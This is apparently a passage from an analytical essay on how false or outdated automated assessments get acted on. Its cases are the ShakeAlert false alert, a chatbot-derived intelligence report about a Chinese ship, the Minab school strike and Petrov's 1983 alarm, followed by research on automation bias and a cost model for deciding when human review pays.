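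Two other faults in GDELT distort whole maps. When it can't identify an event's precise location, it places the event at the centre of the country, so its map of the war in Yemen showed a hotspot in a largely unpopulated area. It also checks for repeat mentions only in the first 15 minutes after an event appears. News outlets update stories about large massacres for days, so the deadliest events produce the most duplicates.

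Human coders also produce different counts, so they don't provide a single ground truth. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths from political violence, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose data is also coded by researchers, recorded 28. Most of the difference comes from definitions. Uppsala requires identified groups and at least 25 deaths a year in a conflict, which excludes most killings by unnamed gangs working for drug cartels. A program that copied ACLED perfectly would appear to greatly overcount deaths when scored against Uppsala's data, so an error rate for machine-coded violence means little unless the definition used is also given.

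### Why few systems allow this kind of audit

The test-ban centre's record is unusual because it keeps both the automatic lists and the corrected ones, linked by identification numbers. Many databases overwrite their earlier versions, which is why the study of ACLED's reporting delays had to use weekly downloads.

The centre also pays analysts to search for events that the software did not list. Without this search, its archive would show few of the events the software missed.

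Even in this case, outsiders can rarely repeat the comparison. At the end of 2025, only 60 people in 13 countries had access to the monitoring data under the CTBTO's research contracts. CTBTO staff produced much of the evidence on the organization's bulletins, though they published results that reflect badly on both its analysts and its software.

An assessment issued without human review, like some of the NGA's machine-generated products, has no corrected version to compare it with. An agency could still check a random sample afterwards. Checking 200 entries would measure the share of false ones to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring misses takes more work, because the agency would have to sample places where the software reported nothing. If one such place in 1,000 had a real event, checking 1,000 of them would find only one missed event on average.

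## Cases in which a false or outdated assessment was acted on

An archive like the test-ban centre's shows how often software is wrong, but not what happens when a wrong assessment reaches someone who can act on it. The main evidence on that comes from case reports, in which investigators or journalists reconstruct a single episode. Public accounts of three recent episodes are detailed enough to trace the error from the data to the action. In an older episode, a person refused to act.

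### An earthquake that never happened

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early warning system for the West Coast, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No earthquake had occurred, and nobody had reviewed the alert before it went out.

The data behind the false ShakeAlert alert came from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that faulty communications between Reno and the system's processing centres produced false readings from three of the seismometers. A fourth malfunctioned. The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise, which is common there but rarely strong enough to matter.

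ShakeAlert's software interpreted signals from five stations as a single earthquake. Three of the stations shared a malfunction, so the system had at most three independent readings. It is still odd that the other two went wrong at the same moment. Some of the malfunctions may have lasted for hours or days, so one loud noise could have completed the pattern at any time. The USGS notice does not give their duration.

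The claim reached phones through the government's Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Such alerts tell people to drop, cover and hold on, but omit how many stations recorded the shaking and the system's confidence level.

An automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025), created five minutes after the first message, is more detailed but also misleading. It gives Carson City about 7 seconds of warning, Reno 12 and South Lake Tahoe 15. Those are roughly the times that the more damaging S waves need to travel the 23, 41 and 52 km from the supposed epicentre. They would be correct only if the alert had gone out the instant the earthquake began, which is impossible because the waves must first reach a sensor. The summary leaves the earthquake's starting time and confirmed location blank, which hints that something was wrong, but the template still printed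 the warning times. It also lists zero reporting stations within 100 km. That would be very suspicious for a real earthquake of this size near Carson City, although the zero may only mean that the software had no confirmed epicentre to measure from.

Nobody was in a position to stop the false earthquake alert. The software has safeguards against false signals of this kind, but USGS says they were insufficient. People near the supposed epicentre could tell within seconds that the alert was wrong, because they felt no shaking.

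The alert was false, but USGS describes its analysis of why the safeguards failed as preliminary. It plans to change how the software recognises false signals while keeping alerts extremely fast. These aims conflict, because waiting for the P waves to reach one more station, 20 km farther away, would take about 3 seconds, nearly half the time the S waves would need to reach Carson City.

One false alert is weak evidence of ShakeAlert's overall reliability. Neither the notice nor the summary gives the number of alerts ShakeAlert has sent since public alerts began in California in 2019, or the number of damaging earthquakes it has missed. A useful record would also separate alerts for earthquakes that never happened from alerts that misstated a real earthquake's size or location. Even a complete record would leave some doubt, because strong earthquakes are rare. If the Nevada alert were the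 only false one in 100, the long-run share of false alerts could still be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Many articles, including the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN and so don't independently confirm it.

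Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest originated with US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, and that an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications, and its output indicated that the ship carried parts of a nuclear weapons programme. One source told CNN that the resulting report was "entirely false".

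CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the components, connected a harmless item on the manifest with an intercepted message about something else, or mistaken an industrial part with several possible uses for a weapons part. Checking the manifest would easily expose an invented item, but catching the other two mistakes takes someone who knows the trade or the intercepts.

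The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a detailed account of the CNN story by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, describes the report as the kind of document that military officials trust. The original chat would have shown that the claim came from a chatbot, but the finished report looked like any other. It is unclear whether the chatbot's answer included any caveats that the rewriting removed.

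The analyst, who had both the chatbot's answer and the intelligence behind it, had the best chance of catching the error. Commanders who saw only the report had little to compare it with. They treated it as accurate, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined it more closely. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that these officials discovered the use of AI, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship.

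According to all the accounts, officials caught the mistake, but it is unclear who they were or what made them look again. The safeguards worked, though very late, if a routine check before every boarding caught it, but the outcome was mostly luck if someone just happened to find the wording strange.

The retellings differ more on who made the mistake. A summary line in The Straits Times says that an analyst misidentified the cargo, while NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* and most others say that the chatbot did. The longer accounts make it more likely that the chatbot made the error and that the analyst was at fault for passing it on. Engadget writes that the US nearly attacked the ship, but the other accounts describe preparations for an armed boarding.

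It is not known whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The ship's destination is also unknown. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not comment.

One of CNN's sources said that this was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies. Others said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that young analysts in particular tend to trust the tools too much. These remarks are plausible, but they include no error count or second example that anyone could check.

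### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most public information about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, contains Bloomberg's account.

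Evidence that the building was a school was easy to find. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and the school had its own website.

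The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years but didn't update the database, which still listed it as a military facility.

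That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the critical entries on the country took more than a year.

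The observations of Minab were delayed rather than sparse or degraded. By the day of the strike, the delay in the targeting database had reached about nine years.

The inference was that a site once classified as military still was. Staff entered the site, along with many others, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations, which combines more than 150 data inputs. The site became a recommended target for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. People involved in the investigation said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

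Under US doctrine, a proposed target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, so many people could in principle have caught the mistake. But these stages provide little protection if they all rely on the same entry. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility, for example, will judge whether it is lawful to strike a naval facility.

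Officials can recheck what a target is in two other ways. The first is target vetting, in which they review new imagery and any disagreement about the site. Doctrine makes this step optional, although a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a campaign was "unthinkable". US Central Command, which carried out the strike, vetted targets before the war, but the investigation has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedure. The second is a review by teams that specialize in preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had cut most of these teams, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one, and no one from them reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the site.

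On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Officials involved in the investigation later said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why staff expected this.

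Former military officials told Semafor that the people who fed Maven outdated information were at fault for the Minab school strike. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions about targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently.

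These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The wrong classification was years old and would have been in the database whatever software the planners used, so AI probably did not create the error. But it may have made the error harder to catch by speeding up the work and giving staff the false impression that someone or something had checked the entries. It is uncertain how much difference this made, because people working at a normal pace had also reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged.

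After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. An automatic check was therefore technically possible, though it might have missed this entry without access to the analyst's note or recent images.

Responsibility also remains in dispute. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, and President Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry linked the strike to an American missile. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on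 plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials intended to delay the Pentagon's report until after the elections at the earliest.

The death tolls differ too. In March, Military Times gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, while the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, gave at least 175. The Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 in June. In September the UN mission put the figure at more than 150. Shalev cites 156 from Minab's prosecutor and 157 from independent investigators. The September figures are probably the most reliable, because they agree closely and the prosecutor's includes a breakdown by category, with schoolchildren, teachers and a bus driver among those listed. Estimates of the number of children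 killed vary much less, from about 120 to at least 123.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a person overriding a false machine warning occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket launches. The system misclassified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust and reported one launch, then four more.

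Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, received the warning as an alarm marked highly reliable. He had little to check it against, since ground radar could not confirm an attack until the missiles were much closer. He nevertheless told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had not been certain, but that he did not trust the new satellite system and thought a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles when the United States had about a thousand.

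Historians disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation. Much of the story rests on his own recollections, which became public only in the 1990s.

### What never becomes a case

These errors became public for reasons mostly unrelated to how common such errors are. People who received the Nevada alert could feel that the ground was still. The ship became news because four people talked to a broadcaster. The Minab record led to an investigation because the building was full of children. If the same kind of outdated entry had led to a missile strike on an empty warehouse, few people outside the Pentagon would have heard of it.

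Case reports cannot establish a failure rate because they provide neither the total number of failures nor the number of assessments. Suppose analysts issue 12,000 AI-assisted reports in a year, and three serious errors become public. If there were no others, one report in 4,000 was seriously wrong. If only one serious error in 50 becomes public, there were 150 of them, or one in every 80 reports.

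These cases are also all false alarms, in which the system or record indicated an earthquake, a weapon or a military target that was not there. Misses rarely produce stories like these because they don't prompt an operation. If a chatbot had overlooked real weapons components on another ship, perhaps nobody would ever have known. A reader who judged automated assessments by their famous failures might therefore demand higher thresholds for raising an alarm, without seeing how many more misses this would cause.

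Successes are even harder to find. An analyst who notices a chatbot's mistake deletes the sentence, and journalists don't report on a correct summary of a quiet border. The same selection affects stories about human judgement. Petrov is famous because he was right to distrust the warning system, but people have also dismissed warnings that were correct. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of Japanese aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. When they reported it, the officer on duty told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers.

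## What human checking adds and when acting without it is justified

To measure how often people wrongly accept or reject a machine's output, psychologists give them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their wings and tails. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per image, and each aircraft was partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

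Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

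Switching was sometimes right, though, because half the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little ability to judge correctly on their own.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. When the AI was wrong about an easier image, cadets followed it in 8.3% of cases (95% range 4.4 to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3%), after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the three years between the surveys may also have contributed.

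The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets' extra trust was based only on the description.

Experts who check an AI's suggestions can do much worse when those suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although all the radiologists could see the images, the inexperienced ones rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell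 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to sway. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and the AI's advice moved them across a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of those they corrected a mistake, and in 38 (about 7% of all assessments) they abandoned a right answer. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures because it is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right.

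Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Attitudes to AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who were sceptical of AI wrongly changed more correct suggestions, but they missed fewer real errors and were more accurate overall.

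### What reviewers catch

Reviewers who see no obvious fault tend to stop looking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence that was on their screen.

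Good evidence on reviewers who see only a summary is scarce. The nearest experiment is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which people checked an agent's work from a list of its steps mixed with summaries. They missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

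The share of errors that people catch varies widely with the task. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person ran three experiments with several AI agents and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. The agents found many problems by reading code and logs, while the person helped by noticing results that made no physical sense.

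*For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in the consultation can compare the note with their own memory of it, but an official reading about a distant border has no such memory to draw on. Even clinicians find omissions hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

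### An author who cannot be questioned

A reviewer who doubts a colleague's report can ask her why she believed one source and discounted another. SC Media argues that standards such as ICD 203 cannot be enforced unless reviewers can ask such questions.

A reader can put the same question to a language model, but the reply is new text and may have little to do with how the model reached its conclusion. In the tests on African conflict reports, the general models' explanations seldom mentioned the inserted phrase that had changed their answer. Explanations don't reliably help reviewers either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that a stated rationale can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

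An assessment with no one to question is no less likely to be true, but it is harder to check.

### Borrowed authority

A well-organised two-page assessment with graded confidence levels used to be weak evidence of care, because its writer had probably spent time on the sources. A language model produces the same two pages in seconds whether the evidence is strong or weak, so readers can no longer infer much from the presentation.

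Readers have not fully adjusted to machine-written text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants judging who had written research abstracts recognised machine-written ones in only 3 of 33 cases. One participant praised the clarity of a machine-written abstract and attributed it to a "well educated researcher". In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews said they would trust its summaries without further human checking.

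The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites it as a case in which nothing about the output marked it as wrong. The same was true of the Chinese ship report once AI had put the chatbot's answer into the standard format.

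In *We Have Been Here Before* (2026), Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, describes having a leading AI model compare a 1960 article about computers in intelligence with today's debate about AI, then help draft an essay on the result. He found the model fast and useful for comparing texts and producing drafts. Without supervision, though, it made everything sound more complete than it was and tended to sound authoritative rather than admit uncertainty. He concludes that AI is useful "only under supervision" and warns that readers easily mistake orderly paragraphs for judgement.

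The CIA's planned AI assistants could make a draft's form even less informative about the quality of its evidence. According to Defense One, they will draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. If that comparison covers only wording, every draft will pass, including those with poor evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the studies it reviewed did not directly test how much fluency adds to automation bias, so the size of this effect is still unknown.

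### Repetition that looks like corroboration

Circular reporting occurs when one claim returns through several channels and seems to confirm itself. Human agencies have always had this problem, and the many news articles about the Chinese ship, all based on CNN's, are a harmless example. Software makes circular reporting easier because a search tool can retrieve an archived machine summary and use it as a source for the next one. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses language models to summarise huge volumes of public data. A growing share of public text is now machine-written.

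A small chance of copying destroys most of the value of a second report. Suppose an independent source reports a bridge collapse 50% of the time when the bridge has collapsed and 5% of the time when it has not. Such a report is ten times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 10. Now suppose there is a chance s that the second report simply repeats the first, whatever the facts. It then multiplies the odds by only

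(s + (1 − s) × 0.5) / (s + (1 − s) × 0.05)

At s = 10%, this is 3.8. At s = 50%, it is 1.4, and the second report is nearly worthless.

Asking several models the same question is a weak check. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, so their agreement may reflect the training rather than the truth. Circular reporting, in which several documents repeat one observation and appear to confirm each other, can be corrected by tracing each claim to its original observation and counting observations instead of documents. A system can do this only if every summary is archived with a record of its sources.

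### Who decides how much evidence is enough

A statement such as "the ship is carrying weapons components" hides a decision, made by a person or built into the software's settings, that the evidence was strong enough to drop the "possibly". Philosophers call the risk of error in such a decision inductive risk. How strong the evidence should be depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

If P is the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of acting on a false claim and M the cost of ignoring a true one, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F and ignoring the claim has one of P × M. Acting is better when

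P > F / (F + M)

Evacuating a village for a flood that never comes might do 1 unit of harm, while failing to evacuate before a real one does 20. Evacuation is then justified when the probability of a flood is above 1/21, or about 5%. If boarding an innocent ship does ten times as much harm as letting a guilty one pass, boarding is justified only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A 60% probability therefore justifies the evacuation but not the boarding. A system can't choose the right threshold without information about which decision its assessment will inform.

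Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that, instead of accepting a hypothesis, they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Jeffrey's advice is good, and software could easily follow it, but it doesn't remove the value judgements. By the time a system states a probability for the whole border, whoever set its detection threshold has already weighed misses against false alarms for every later user.

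### The case for relying on software anyway

Defenders of automation answer that people have the same faults. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, notes that a finished human report also leaves out most of its reasoning, including the alternatives the analyst considered and the biases she suspected in her sources. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* gives evidence that human reviewers are inconsistent, citing experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which about half of the accepted papers would have had a different result with different reviewers.

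Evidence that human experts are overconfident is mixed. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that political experts were far too confident in their forecasts. But a 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts well calibrated and, if anything, slightly too cautious. These analysts used numerical probabilities and reviewed each other's drafts, so the procedure may matter more than whether the forecaster is human.

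Another reply is that people can reasonably rely on something they don't understand if it has a good record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. Martin observes that policymakers already delegate to analysts whose sources they cannot inspect. This reply seems right to me within limits, and opacity matters much less where outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers.

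However, the record has to be long enough and concern the same kind of claim. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists came to trust the system after ten correct suggestions. Those ten cases could not rule out an error rate of about a quarter, because a system that is wrong 26% of the time will still be right ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The system was wrong in 30% of the cases that followed. A record of 10,000 accurate ship counts would be long enough, but would provide almost no evidence about a claim that one of the ships carries nuclear components.

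The Cipher Brief article proposes building such records by storing each judgement as it was made and later scoring it with the Brier score. It acknowledges that this would not in itself make analysts more accurate. The records would show which person or software was wrong and which assumption caused the mistake.

The best evidence for automation concerns tracing findings to their sources. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a debt claim meets the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. The assistant linked its findings to citations. In 204 paired case reviews, it raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on individual requirements by 24 to 34%. Errors about the outstanding balance fell by 62%. Software can easily attach a source to every sentence, which few human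 analysts do.

This advantage exists only if the links are specific. SC Media says a bibliography at the end of a generated report is not enough, because it doesn't connect any source to any judgement. It asks for a source for each claim, the reason for each confidence level, and labels that distinguish retrieved facts from inferences. Even then, the benefit may be smaller for regional assessments than for court cases, because court files contain most of what the reviewer needs, whereas citations can't help a reviewer check border sites that nobody photographed.

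### When review pays

Whether to review an assessment before acting on it depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the assessment is wrong.
- c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.
- L is the loss from acting on an error.
- D is the cost of the delay.
- r is the share of true assessments that the reviewer wrongly rejects.
- B is the benefit lost with each of those.

Review pays when

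p × c × L > D + (1 − p) × r × B

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. Suppose p = 0.1, c = 0.8, L = 100, D = 5, r = 0.05 and B = 20. Of every 100 assessments, 10 are wrong, and the reviewer stops 8 of them, which prevents a loss of 800 units. Delay causes a loss of 500 units. The reviewer also rejects 4.5 of the 90 true assessments, which causes a loss of another 90. Per assessment, review prevents a loss of 8 units and causes a loss of 5.9.

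Changing a single number can reverse the result, as the following invented cases show.

| Case | p | c | L | D | r | B | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 8 | 5.9 | Review |
| Same, but the reviewer sees only a summary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 5.9 | Act |
| Earthquake warning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 45 | 0 | 50 | 0.18 | 45 | Act |
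| Boarding a ship, with hours to spare | 0.02 | 0.6 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 120 | 9.9 | Review |

In the second case, a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors causes more loss than she prevents. With the other numbers unchanged, she would have to catch at least 59% to break even. That is well above the 12 to 26% in the X-ray experiments and well below the 88% for medical notes. An agency that adds a weak reviewer to satisfy a rule gets the delay but little of the protection, and would do better to give her the photographs.

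An earthquake warning is worthless once the shaking has arrived, so a review that takes a minute destroys the entire benefit of the true warnings (0.9 × 50 = 45). A wrongful rejection can then do no further harm, so r is zero in that row. A false alarm mostly makes people take cover briefly. With these numbers, review would be worthwhile only if more than 96% of the warnings were false. The Nevada alert was embarrassing, but it doesn't justify having a person review future warnings. False alarms may also teach people to ignore warnings, and L should include that effect. Even if L were ten times as high, review would prevent a loss of only 1.8, compared with the 45 lost through delay.

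Boarding a foreign ship is the opposite case. The assessment is wrong only 2% of the time, but a mistake could start a war, and an hour's delay does little harm. Review would still be worthwhile if only one such assessment in 500 were wrong. The delay can do even less harm if people check the assessment while forces are on their way and someone can still call them back.

A person can also overrule a correct machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. In a case like that, B is as large as L, and a tired or frightened reviewer may do more harm than good.

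Agencies can issue an assessment immediately and correct it after human review, as the test-ban centre does with its automatic lists. This works if anyone acting before the review takes only steps they can reverse, such as moving a satellite or putting a rescue team on standby.

### When nobody knows the error rate

The rule needs a value for p, and for many systems nobody has measured one. Rearranging the inequality gives the error rate above which review pays:

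p > (D + r × B) / (c × L + r × B)

In the starting example, this threshold is 6/81, or 7.4%. An agency only needs to know whether p is above or below it. If the plausible values of p run from 10% to 40%, review is the better choice, and further measurement would not change that.

Suppose instead that p could be anything from 2 to 20%. Reviewing wastes about 4.4 units per assessment if p is 2%, while not reviewing loses 10.2 if p is 20%. An agency that wants to limit its worst-case regret should therefore review until it knows more. Checking a random sample would narrow the range, but perhaps not enough. For example, finding 14 errors in 200 assessments would leave a range of roughly 3.5 to 10.5%, which still includes the threshold.

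Underestimating the error rate also makes reviewers check less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with reviewers of drafted briefs, though the reviewers appear to have been language models, not people. Some were told the true error rate, 30%, and others were told it was 3%. In the misinformed group, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went to the client with a wrong figure. None did in the correctly informed group. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

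People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when nobody misleads them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As software improves, the share of errors a reviewer catches (c) may therefore fall along with the error rate (p), and human review that was worthwhile last year may no longer be.

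An average error rate can also hide the best policy, which may be to review only some assessments. Suppose 80 of 100 assessments are routine and wrong 2% of the time, while the other 20 are unusual and wrong 42% of the time. The average is still 10%. With the other numbers from the starting example, reviewing all 100 gains 210 units. Reviewing only the 20 unusual ones gains about 560, because reviewing the routine ones loses more through delay than it gains by catching errors. This requires a system with good enough resolution to separate its doubtful assessments from its safe ones.

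An opposing army that learns which reports selective review leaves unchecked can aim its decoys at those, and last year's 2% error rate then no longer indicates this year's. Checking a few routine assessments at random makes this harder, since the opponent can't be sure that any particular deception will escape review.
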